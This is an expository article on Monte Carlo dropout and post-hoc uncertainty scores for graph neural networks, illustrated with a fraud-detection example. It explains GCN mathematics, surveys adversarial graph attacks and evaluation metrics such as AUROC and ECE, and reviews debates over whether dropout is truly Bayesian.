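# Monte Carlo dropout and post-hoc uncertainty estimates for detecting unreliable predictions of graph neural networks

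## Node classification, attacks on graphs, and what an uncertainty score is for

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes with links (edges) between some pairs of them. It computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. One of its most common uses is node classification, where the labels of some nodes are known and the network predicts the rest.

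In a payment network, for example, each account is a node, and two accounts share an edge if money has passed between them. A node's features are the account's age, its country, and the size and timing of its transfers. Investigators have marked a few hundred accounts as fraudulent or honest, and a bank wants to label all the others. A GNN suits this task if fraudulent accounts tend to deal with other fraudulent accounts. This tendency of linked nodes to share a label is called homophily.

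Along with each label, the network returns the probability it assigns to that class, called its confidence. A GNN can be wrong even at 95% confidence, through ordinary error or because someone altered the graph, so high confidence alone is not enough reason for the bank to trust a label. Researchers have two ways to estimate how far to trust each prediction that take little computation. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) repeats the prediction with random parts of the network or graph switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Post-hoc methods compute or correct an uncertainty score for a trained network without retraining it. The best known is temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by one fitted number. Both approaches are useful to the extent that high uncertainty scores identify the nodes whose predictions the bank should not use.

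### How a graph convolutional network labels a node

The standard test subject is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built from one repeated step:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $i$ at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ records which nodes are linked, including a link from every node to itself. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ contains each node's number of links, counting the self-link. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights adjusted in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function.

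For a single node, this is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. Node $j$ enters the sum for node $i$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is the number of links plus one. An account with three partners has $\tilde d = 4$, so its own features get weight 1/4. A partner with no other links has $\tilde d = 2$, so its features get weight $1/\sqrt 8$, about 0.35, which is more than the account's own features get. A partner with 99 links gets 0.05.

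The usual network has two such layers. With $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$, it computes

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\text{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The values inside the softmax are the logits, the raw class scores. Softmax turns the logits $z_{ic}$ of node $i$ into probabilities:

$$p_{ic} = \frac{e^{z_{ic}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}$$

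Softmax converts logits of 2 for "fraudulent" and 0 for "honest" into probabilities of 88% and 12%. The probabilities always add up to one, so softmax cannot indicate that an account belongs to neither class or is unlike any in the training data. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the sum of $-\ln p_{i,y_i}$ over the labelled nodes only, where $y_i$ is the true label of node $i$. Unlabelled accounts still affect training because their neighbours' sums include their features.

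With two layers, the prediction for an account depends only on the account itself, its partners, and their partners. The bank's classification of an account can therefore change without any action by its owner, because a partner changes its behaviour or a stranger creates a link by sending the account a small payment. The prediction depends heavily on the neighbours, so whoever controls the links can influence it. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN, against 55.9% for a two-layer network that had the same kind of input but no graph.

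Graph neural networks can be trained transductively or inductively. Transductive training uses the features and links of the test nodes but not their labels. In inductive training the test nodes are absent, and the network has to label nodes that join the graph later. For a bank, scoring last year's accounts once is a transductive task, while scoring new accounts every morning is an inductive one. Inductive use carries the added risk that the new part of the graph may not resemble the old one.

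### Attacks on the graph

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the network's weights are fixed, while a poisoning attack changes it before training, so that the network learns from the altered graph. A targeted attack aims at one node or a few. A global attack, as *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) defines it, produces a single altered graph on which the network mislabels a large share of the test nodes.

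Attackers can add or delete edges, alter features, or insert fake nodes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example close to the bank's case, in which fraudsters fake connections with several high-credit customers to evade a detection model. Attackers can also change the prediction for a node without manipulating that node. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and manipulates them to change the prediction for another account outside the fraudster's control. The paper calls this an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct one.

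Three attacks recur in the experiments:

- Nettack, from the same 2018 work, changes edges and features one at a time, within a fixed budget, to flip the label of one chosen node.
- Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, adds and deletes edges before training to lower accuracy across the whole graph.
- DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally") deletes edges between nodes of the same label and adds edges between nodes of different labels.

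Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) proposed DICE in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* as a simple method for a group to hide from community-detection software. Researchers later adopted it as a crude way to attack GNNs by destroying homophily.

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran seven attacks under one protocol on networks they had first tuned properly. Each attack targeted 50 nodes that the network had labelled correctly. On the citation graph Cora, Nettack flipped 29.6% of a GCN's targets by changing a single edge after training, and 33.5% when the network was retrained on the altered graph (poisoning). With five changes, attacks flipped up to about 70%. Averaged over three graphs and four types of network, Nettack with one edge flipped 27.8% of targets after training and 32.5% with poisoning. This gap is modest,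 although poisoning has a reputation for being more damaging, which *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) repeats.

Global attacks can make GNNs perform worse than a simple baseline that ignores all links, as Zügner and Günnemann showed. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual gradient-based search for edges with an evolutionary one and lowered accuracy by about an additional 11% on average compared with the best earlier attack. Older results therefore understate how much an attacker can reduce accuracy.

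The budgets in global attacks can be too large to keep the changes to individual nodes subtle, though. On Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, changing 5% of the edges means 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that such a budget lets an attacker replace the entire neighbourhood of many nodes.

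Gosch and colleagues also found a deeper flaw in evasion tests that use transductive training. If the network has already seen the clean graph with all its test nodes, a defender can store that graph and swap it back in at prediction time. They prove that this gives perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy, even if the network has learned nothing about attacks. They also showed that the reported gains of an earlier defence came mostly from a milder form of the same leak, since its training used the network's predictions for the clean test nodes as extra labels. Zügner and colleagues had already objected that a transductive network trains on the test nodes, so a realistic attack on it would be a poisoning attack. Good evasion results on a transductive benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a network will resist attacks when a bank uses it to score new accounts.

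Comparing the whole graph before and after an attack can miss small changes. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried four common statistical tests of this kind on Cora, against an attacker who chose edges with the test in mind. The results stayed near zero until the attacker had added between 5% and 12% of the original number of edges, and none reached statistical significance below 10%. Nettack needs only one edge, so any method that detects it will have to work node by node, which is why a per-node uncertainty score is appealing.

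### Two reasons to be uncertain

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. For example, an account might trade equally with known fraudsters and honest shops, and its transfers might be consistent with either fraud or honest trade. The bank could label ten thousand more accounts and still be unable to classify this one. Woodley and Tolloso (2026), in *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks*, count missing edges among the causes. If half of an account's transfers went through another bank, the graph would lack the evidence those transfers provide.

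Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a new country, where salaries arrive weekly and most people pay by phone. Anyone who knows the country may find the first accounts there easy to classify, but the network has no labelled examples of them. A few hundred labelled examples would fix the problem.

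The distinction is harder to apply to a graph than to state, because disagreement among an account's neighbours could be read as either ambiguity or ignorance. In *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) compare methods that handle this differently. One design treats conflict among neighbours as aleatoric, while a close variant allows it to count as epistemic. They also object that researchers mostly judge epistemic scores by whether they detect unusual nodes, which does not test whether the uncertainty shrinks as the graph grows.

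Plain softmax confidence reflects total uncertainty and does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks*, warn that this leads to false confidence when the test data differ from the training data. An attack may also raise neither kind. A fraudulent account with a few purchased links to ordinary customers can resemble an ordinary customer, a case well represented in the training data.

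### Four kinds of node to flag

"Flag the unreliable predictions" can mean several things, and they call for different scores.

| Kind of node | Example in the payment network | Is the label wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | An honest shop that happens to serve a fraud ring | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD): unlike the training nodes | An account from the new country | Often, not always |
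| Attacked | A fraudulent account with purchased links to honest customers | Depends on whether the attack worked |
| Attacked but still correctly classified | The same account, which the network still marks as fraudulent | No |

Misclassified, out-of-distribution (OOD) and attacked nodes overlap only partly. In an ordinary test, most misclassified nodes were not affected by an attack. An OOD node from a class absent in training is always misclassified, because the network cannot output the right label, but an OOD node with unusual features and a familiar class may be classified correctly. Attacked nodes are not OOD in the usual sense, because outliers occur naturally, while attackers change the graph deliberately and usually try to keep the changes inconspicuous.

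The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. In the one-edge Nettack experiment of Ngo and colleagues, about 70% of the attacked Cora nodes were still classified correctly. A perfect detector of attacks would flag these nodes, but a perfect detector of wrong predictions would not. No single ranking can do both, so a score that fails to detect attacked nodes may be defective, or it may be correctly low where the prediction survived. With five edge changes, the proportions roughly reverse and the two goals become much more similar. Any result on attacked graphs therefore depends on the strength of the attack and on which nodes the experimenters counted as bad.

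Research outside graphs has long separated misclassification detection from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats the two as separate problems. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) also defines OOD detection separately, as accepting an input only if its score reaches a threshold, with the aim of rejecting inputs from outside the training distribution whatever their label. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues for treating both tasks as parts of a single task, failure detection. Yet according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), evaluations still mostly handle them separately, although a working system encounters both kinds of input at once. The bank encounters both kinds and also faces attackers.

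### Measuring whether a score works

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad node has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the uncertainty score tends to rank bad nodes as safer than good ones. "Bad" can refer to any row of the table above, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which row the experimenters chose.

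Meneghini and colleagues found that how well an uncertainty score detects OOD nodes can depend heavily on the kind of node. They tested nine uncertainty-aware GNNs on PubMed, another citation graph, with three kinds of OOD node. For S-BGCN-K, which uses dropout to estimate uncertainty, the epistemic score had an AUROC of 1.000 when the OOD nodes had Gaussian noise in their features. The AUROC fell to 0.288, well below chance, when the noise was random zeros and ones, and was 0.500 for nodes from classes left out of training. The aleatoric score of the same network showed the opposite pattern, with AUROCs of 0.001, 0.679 and 0.627 on the same three tests. Results for other models varied less, and for some of them the epistemic score was best in all three tests. Still, a bank that had validated S-BGCN-K on Gaussian noise alone would have greatly overestimated how well its epistemic score detects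 the other two kinds of OOD node.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the bad nodes are. Suppose a GNN labels 10,000 accounts and gets 500 wrong, and a threshold on the uncertainty score performs decently as a detector, catching 80% of the errors and flagging 10% of the correct predictions. It flags 400 wrong predictions and 950 right ones, so about 70% of the flags are false alarms.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged nodes. If they go to a human investigator, two numbers matter: the coverage, or share of nodes on which the bank still acts automatically, and the error rate among those. With uncertainty score $u_i$, predicted label $\hat y_i$ and threshold $\tau$,

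$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{|\{i:u_i\le\tau\}|}{n},\qquad \text{error}(\tau)=\frac{|\{i:u_i\le\tau,\;\hat y_i\neq y_i\}|}{|\{i:u_i\le\tau\}|}$$

In the example, the bank keeps the predictions for 8,650 accounts, a coverage of 86.5%, and 100 of them are wrong. This lowers the error rate from 5% to about 1.2% but requires 1,350 manual reviews. Flagging the same number at random would have left the error rate at 5%. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the error rate further but requires more reviews, as long as the score ranks errors above correct predictions. Flagging attacked nodes that kept their correct label uses up reviews without removing any errors. A fraud team may still want to see these nodes, since they show that someone is attacking the graph.

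The third measure concerns the confidence values themselves. A network is well calibrated if, of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

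Here acc is the share of correct predictions in the group and conf is the mean confidence. If half of the nodes have 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 65% confidence and 70% accuracy, the ECE is $0.5\times0.15+0.5\times0.05=0.10$.

A low ECE does not mean that a network's confidence is good at detecting errors. A network that gives every node a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for errors and correct predictions. Conversely, an uncertainty score can rank every error above every correct prediction and still be badly calibrated. ECE is also an average over the graph, so fifty attacked nodes among PubMed's 19,717 could all be wrong at full confidence and add at most about 0.0025 to it. When a method lowers ECE, the bank therefore learns that confidences match accuracy more closely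 on average, but it still has to check the particular accounts it worries about.

### The benchmark graphs

Most experiments run on the three citation networks that Kipf and Welling used. Nodes are scientific documents, edges are citations, features record which words occur in a document, and the label is its topic.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Labelled for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
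| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 5.2% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.6% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 0.3% |

In this standard set-up, the network trains on 20 labels per class, which makes 140 labelled nodes on Cora and 60 on PubMed. Results under the same dataset name are not always comparable, because other papers split the data differently and the graphs come in several versions. Ngo and colleagues list 5,069 edges for Cora and 3,668 for Citeseer, and they train on 10% of the nodes. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes.

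None of the three closely resembles a payment network. They are small, strongly homophilous datasets built for transductive learning, which has the drawback for evasion tests described above. Their nodes also have few links, averaging about four in Cora and fewer than three in Citeseer. One fake edge makes up half the neighbourhood of a node that had a single link, but only about 2% for a node that had fifty. Ngo and colleagues found in poisoning tests that attacks on undefended networks flipped only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most links. They conclude that sparse benchmarks have made GNNs look more fragile than they would be on the denser graphs of real applications.

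## How Monte Carlo dropout works on a graph, and what its theory supports

A trained GNN gives the same confidence in a prediction however often the bank runs it. A confidence of 95% therefore doesn't show whether most networks that fit the training labels would give a similar result, or only this one. With Monte Carlo dropout, a single network can give varying predictions over many runs, which takes less compute than training many networks.

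Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step it sets each hidden unit to zero with probability $r$, the drop rate, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one unit. Engineers normally switch it off for prediction and scale the weights to compensate. MC dropout leaves it on:

1. Train the GNN with dropout.
2. Keep dropout on and run the network $T$ times on the same graph, drawing new random zeros each time. Pass $t$ gives node $i$ the probabilities $p_{ic}^{(t)}$ over the classes $c$.
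3. Average the softmax outputs, $\bar p_{ic}=\frac1T\sum_t p_{ic}^{(t)}$, and predict the class with the highest average.
4. Compute an uncertainty score for each node from its $T$ sets of probabilities, and flag the nodes with the highest scores.

### The Bayesian argument

Nothing in these steps explains why the variation between passes should say anything about ignorance. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, supplied an argument. They started from a weakness of softmax. A network fits one function to the training data, and far from that data its logits can keep growing, which softmax turns into near certainty. Many other functions would fit the same data and disagree with it there. Bayesian inference averages over all of them:

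$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega$$

Here $\omega$ stands for all the weights and $D$ for the training data. The posterior $p(\omega\mid D)$ is the plausibility of each setting of the weights once the data are in, starting from a prior $p(\omega)$. For a neural network nobody can compute this integral exactly. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ to minimise

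$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega+\text{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

The first term is small when weights drawn from $q$ fit the training labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much $q$ differs from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a $q$ that takes one fixed weight matrix per layer and sets random columns of it to zero, so drawing weights from $q$ is the same as running one dropout pass. Estimating the first term with a single random draw per training example gives the ordinary training loss under dropout. The second term is approximately weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits $q$, and averaging $T$ passes approximates the integral. Strictly, the proof concerns a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a distribution directly over functions.

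The proof requires dropout before every layer of weights, and the strength of the weight decay must match the prior, the noise level and the number of training examples. Practitioners mostly tune both for accuracy. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Gal and Ghahramani themselves put dropout only before the last layer, following common practice.

In that experiment they rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step, and the network labelled the twelve resulting images as five 1s, two 5s and five 7s. For the images in the middle, the class scores varied widely over 100 passes and overlapped, although individual softmax outputs could be very high. They also trained networks with 1,024 units per layer on about 200 measurements of atmospheric CO₂. Well beyond the data, the ordinary network confidently predicted a senseless value. MC dropout's prediction was also senseless, but it had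 a wide spread around it. The spread kept growing with distance from the data with ReLU activations and levelled off with tanh, so the way uncertainty grows depends on the architecture as well as the data.

### Four scores and three nodes

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, $H[p]=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$. With two classes it runs from 0, for certainty, to $\ln 2\approx0.693$, for an even split. Leaving out the node index, the usual scores are

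$$\text{predictive entropy}=H[\bar p],\qquad \text{expected entropy}=\frac1T\sum_{t}H\bigl[p^{(t)}\bigr]$$

$$\text{mutual information}=H[\bar p]-\frac1T\sum_{t}H\bigl[p^{(t)}\bigr],\qquad \text{variance}_c=\frac1T\sum_{t}\bigl(p_c^{(t)}-\bar p_c\bigr)^2$$

Predictive entropy represents total uncertainty. Expected entropy represents the aleatoric part, since it is high when the individual passes give uncertain predictions. Mutual information and variance represent the epistemic part, since they are high when the predictions differ between passes. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used a split of this kind to choose informative examples to label. Some graph networks are trained to output related quantities directly, such as vacuity (too little evidence) and dissonance (conflicting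 evidence).

Suppose the bank runs four passes on three accounts and records the probability of "honest":

| Node | Four passes | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| C (really fraudulent) | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |

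Node A could be the account that trades equally with fraudsters and honest shops. Every thinned network assigns it similar probabilities of being fraudulent and honest, and more labels would probably not help. On node B, each thinned network is nearly certain, but the networks predict different classes, which suggests that the training labels don't determine its class. The two nodes look identical after averaging, and only splitting the uncertainty into expected entropy and mutual information distinguishes them.

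The bank most needs to catch node C, but no score flags it. Its predictive entropy is the lowest of the three, and its mutual information and variance are zero. Running more passes would not help if they all returned the same wrong answer. MC dropout can reveal an error only if removing parts of the network changes or weakens the prediction. A fraudulent account whose purchased links make it look like a typical customer may well look like one under every random mask.

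A similar case appears in *A General Framework for quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic uncertainty* (Munikoti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), which adds the variance over passes to a second variance that tracks noise in the features, and lists three PubMed nodes as examples. At the highest noise level, the network gave one node a probability of only 0.131 for its true class, out of three classes, and so mislabelled it, yet the node's total variance was 0.0063. Another node, still labelled correctly with a probability of 0.635, had a total variance of 0.0218. A threshold between those two variances would have flagged the correctly labelled node and missed the mislabelled one, though three nodes are too few to show what happens on average.

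The choice of score also matters for nodes A and B. With two classes, predictive entropy ranks nodes exactly as the averaged confidence does, so it improves on a plain softmax only through the averaging. Mutual information does add something new, but it is zero for node A, whose label is as likely to be wrong as right, so on its own it looks like a poor choice for catching ordinary errors. It seems the natural choice for unfamiliar nodes, but according to Wang and colleagues, the split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is meaningful only when the test nodes come from the same distribution as the training nodes, and accounts from the bank's new country do not. This may partly explain why the dropout-based epistemic score that Meneghini and colleagues tested ranged from perfect to worse than chance, depending on the kind of unfamiliar node.

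### What to drop on a graph

In an ordinary network, dropout removes hidden units. A graph offers more choices. In the notation of the graph convolution, with $Z$ and $z$ holding random zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplying entry by entry, they are

$$\text{units:}\quad H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\bigl(\hat A\,(Z\odot H^{(l)})\,W^{(l)}\bigr)$$

$$\text{nodes:}\quad H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\bigl(\hat A\,\text{diag}(z)\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\bigr)$$

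$$\text{edges:}\quad H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\bigl(\hat A_{Z}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\bigr)$$

where $\hat A_Z$ is the normalised link matrix after random links have gone. Take an account with three partners. If units drop out, it still receives something from all three, with parts of each message missing. Dropping a node silences one partner towards everyone. Dropping an edge silences that partner towards this account only.

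Hasanzadeh, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling*, put all three under one scheme, Graph DropConnect. It draws a separate random mask for every edge and every feature channel, and the older methods are special cases in which some of those masks have to be equal. They also gave it a Bayesian reading. The message from node $u$ to node $v$ is $u$'s representation, with some entries set to zero by a mask $z_{vu}$, times the weight matrix. One can move the mask from the message to the weights:

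$$\bigl(h_u\,\text{diag}(z_{vu})\bigr)W=h_u\bigl(\text{diag}(z_{vu})\,W\bigr)=h_u W_{vu}$$

Randomly masking messages is therefore equivalent to giving each edge its own random weight matrix $W_{vu}$, and the variational argument applies, with a distribution over those matrices.

The rewriting is needed even for plain dropout. In Gal and Ghahramani's analysis, each prediction comes from one draw of the weights. In a GCN with a separate mask for each node's units, the sum for node $v$ mixes several draws, one for each neighbour, and independent draws partly cancel. If all nodes had the same number of links, the random part of a node's sum would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of messages. An account with 99 links would show about a fifth of the spread of an account with three, other things being equal. This is partly reasonable, because more neighbours usually mean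 more evidence. But a fraudster who buys links also adds neighbours, and so may reduce the spread while changing the prediction.

Hasanzadeh and colleagues also learn the drop rates during training. A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so they either replace it with a smooth approximation or use a gradient estimator that needs two forward passes. On Cora, a four-layer GCN reached 78.2% accuracy with ordinary dropout and 73.4% with edge dropout. Learning the edge-drop rate raised the edge-dropout accuracy to 80.4%, and the full scheme with learned rates reached 82.2%. The differences were much smaller with two layers, where ordinary dropout reached 81.0% and the full scheme 81.8%.

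Their evidence about uncertainty is weaker. They ran 20 passes, called a prediction "certain" if its predictive entropy was below a threshold, and measured the share of nodes that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. Graph DropConnect beat MC dropout at every threshold from half the maximum uncertainty upwards. But this measure rises with accuracy as well as with better uncertainty estimates. At the top threshold every prediction counts as certain, so the measure equals accuracy, and Graph DropConnect was about four points more accurate on the four-layer Cora networks. An AUROC for detecting errors would have separated the two effects.

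The same work includes a corollary that any GNN that samples its neighbourhoods by random walks, such as GraphSAGE, approximates a Bayesian GNN if one averages over samples at prediction time. This covers many networks, which suggests that calling a network Bayesian guarantees little about the quality of its uncertainty scores.

### Sampling the graph instead of the weights

Edge dropout can also be used alone, without dropping any weights. Huang and Chung (2020) call this Monte Carlo edge dropout in *Edge-variational Graph Convolutional Networks for Uncertainty-aware Disease Prediction*. Their nodes are patients, with features from medical images, and the network learns the strength of each link from other data such as age, gender and scan site. Because nobody knows the true links between patients, they wanted to measure how much a diagnosis depends on the links used. They ran 128 passes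 with random links removed and took the entropy of the averaged prediction.

On brain scans of 871 people, 468 of them with autism spectrum disorder, the mean uncertainty was 0.620 when the links came from random noise, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. It fell to 0.465 when the links were based on gender, 0.394 with gender and age, and 0.307 with site, gender and age. Accuracy rose from 65.7% with random links to 81.1% with all three attributes, but it dropped from 78.5% to 78.1% when age was added to gender, even though uncertainty fell.

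Huang and Chung conclude that the score can identify patients whose diagnosis is doubtful, but their comparison of averages between models doesn't show that yet. A model can be less uncertain on average while its most uncertain patients are no more likely to be misdiagnosed than the rest. Mutual information would have been a closer measure of uncertainty about the links, because predictive entropy also includes the uncertainty that remains within each pass.

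Edge dropout seems useful for detecting attacks that add links to a graph. In a made-up example, a fraudulent account has bought one link to a respectable customer. The network gives "honest" a probability of 95% with the link and 10% without it. If each pass removes each link with probability 0.2, and the other links matter little, about a fifth of the passes will reveal the fraud. The average probability of "honest" is then 78%, and the mutual information is about 0.30, which should stand out. But if the fraudster has bought five links and any two are enough to keep the false label, only 0.7% of the passes reveal the fraud. The score also doesn't distinguish fraud from honest reliance on one link, since an honest shop whose correct label depends on a single genuine link gets the same 0.30.

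### Does the spread shrink as the data grow?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as labels accumulate. Researchers have disputed for years whether the spread of MC dropout predictions does so, and a regression with one input and one weight shows why. In this example, the true weight is 2, the noise variance and average squared input are both 1, and the prior on the weight is standard normal. The exact Bayesian posterior for the weight has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, or about 0.10 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 thesis, analyses dropout in linear regression. With a drop rate of 20%, the fitted weight approaches 2, so for an input of 1 the prediction is about 2 in four passes out of five and 0 in the fifth. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.8 after either 100 or 10,000 examples.

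A real network distributes its computation over many units, which weakens the effect, but the spread then also depends on the network's width. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer stated the general point as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Dropout training minimises an average loss over the data, and copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves that average unchanged, so the distribution over passes stays the same. They concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", but it isolates the cause, which is that the drop rate does not depend on the data. Weight decay does not solve the problem, because Gal and Ghahramani's theory makes the decay weaker as $N$ grows. Weaker decay allows larger weights, which at a fixed drop rate tend to increase the spread.

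The reply is to fit the rate as well. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect and learn the rate by gradient descent, using a smooth stand-in for the random zeros. The variational objective then contains a term

$$-\frac{K}{N}\,\mathcal H(r),\qquad \mathcal H(r)=-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

for a layer with $K$ inputs and $N$ training examples. This term pulls the rate towards 0.5, and the pull weakens as the data grow. On a synthetic regression task, the learned rates started near 0.5 with 10 examples and settled between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, while the epistemic spread fell. In the linear case *Deep Insights* proves that with unlimited data the best rate is zero, so the spread does vanish in the end. Osband and colleagues acknowledge the improvement but note that the method guarantees neither how fast the approximation improves nor how close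 it comes to exact inference.

The shortage of labels in the benchmark graphs is a problem for the repair. Cora has 1,433 features and 140 training labels, so $K/N$ is about 10 in the first layer, and moving the rate from 0 to 0.5 lowers the objective by about 7. By comparison, a network that guesses evenly among Cora's seven classes has an average training loss of only 1.9. Without modification, the objective would therefore set that layer's rate close to 0.5 almost regardless of the labels. In contrast, when Gal and colleagues ran tests on ordinary tables with few inputs and many more rows, the input layer's rate always fell to essentially zero. Hasanzadeh and colleagues also noticed the pull towards 0.5, regarded it as unwelcome in some cases, and put a separate prior on the drop rate.

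Even with plenty of data, the variational objective can be a poor way to choose the dropout rate. In one set of experiments in *Deep Insights*, it favoured a rate of 0.5 although the network predicted held-out data better without dropout. The conflict disappeared with a different assumed noise level or a thousand times more data. One explanation the chapter considers is that the dropout rate is part of the model and inference should not adjust it.

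### Is it Bayesian?

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) argues that MC dropout is not Bayesian. For a model with $P$ weights, dropout puts all its probability on at most $2^P$ settings, each a copy of the same fitted weights with some set to zero. In a regression with ten weights, none of the 1,024 resulting functions was the true one, so the true function had probability zero. The functions form several clusters even when the exact posterior has a single peak, so the clusters come from the dropout masks and don't reflect the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues propose instead that dropout changes the model by adding a prior that favours weights of zero, and then makes only a single best guess at the remaining weights.

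The original argument also has a mathematical flaw, which Ghahramani later helped to analyse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a continuous prior to a distribution concentrated on finitely many points is infinite, so the quantity that dropout supposedly minimises is not properly defined. *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) proposes a substitute, quasi-KL divergence, and derives it as a limit of earlier attempts to justify the method.

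Assigning zero probability to the true function is less serious than it sounds. Any finite collection of functions does this unless it contains that exact function, even if one member is practically indistinguishable from it. The bank needs the spread of predictions to be large where the network has learned too little to predict reliably, and this can be tested without resolving the theoretical question.

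The drop rate is the more practical worry. Le Folgoc and colleagues point out that it controls the spread, and that users choose it by hand, typically for accuracy. This remains common practice. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) searched a grid of settings, found that accuracy peaked at drop rates between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. The thinned networks are non-linear, so nothing guarantees that changing the rate preserves the ranking of nodes by spread. A badly chosen rate could therefore harm the AUROC, though it would not if every node's spread changed in the same proportion.

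Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, directly tested whether MC dropout's spread is larger where data are missing. They fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle, and compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network fitted by a sampling method that needs much more computation. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both gave less certain predictions in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while MC dropout's spread stayed nearly constant everywhere. A two-dimensional version gave the same result, with MC dropout making large errors inside the hole in the data but showing no extra spread there.

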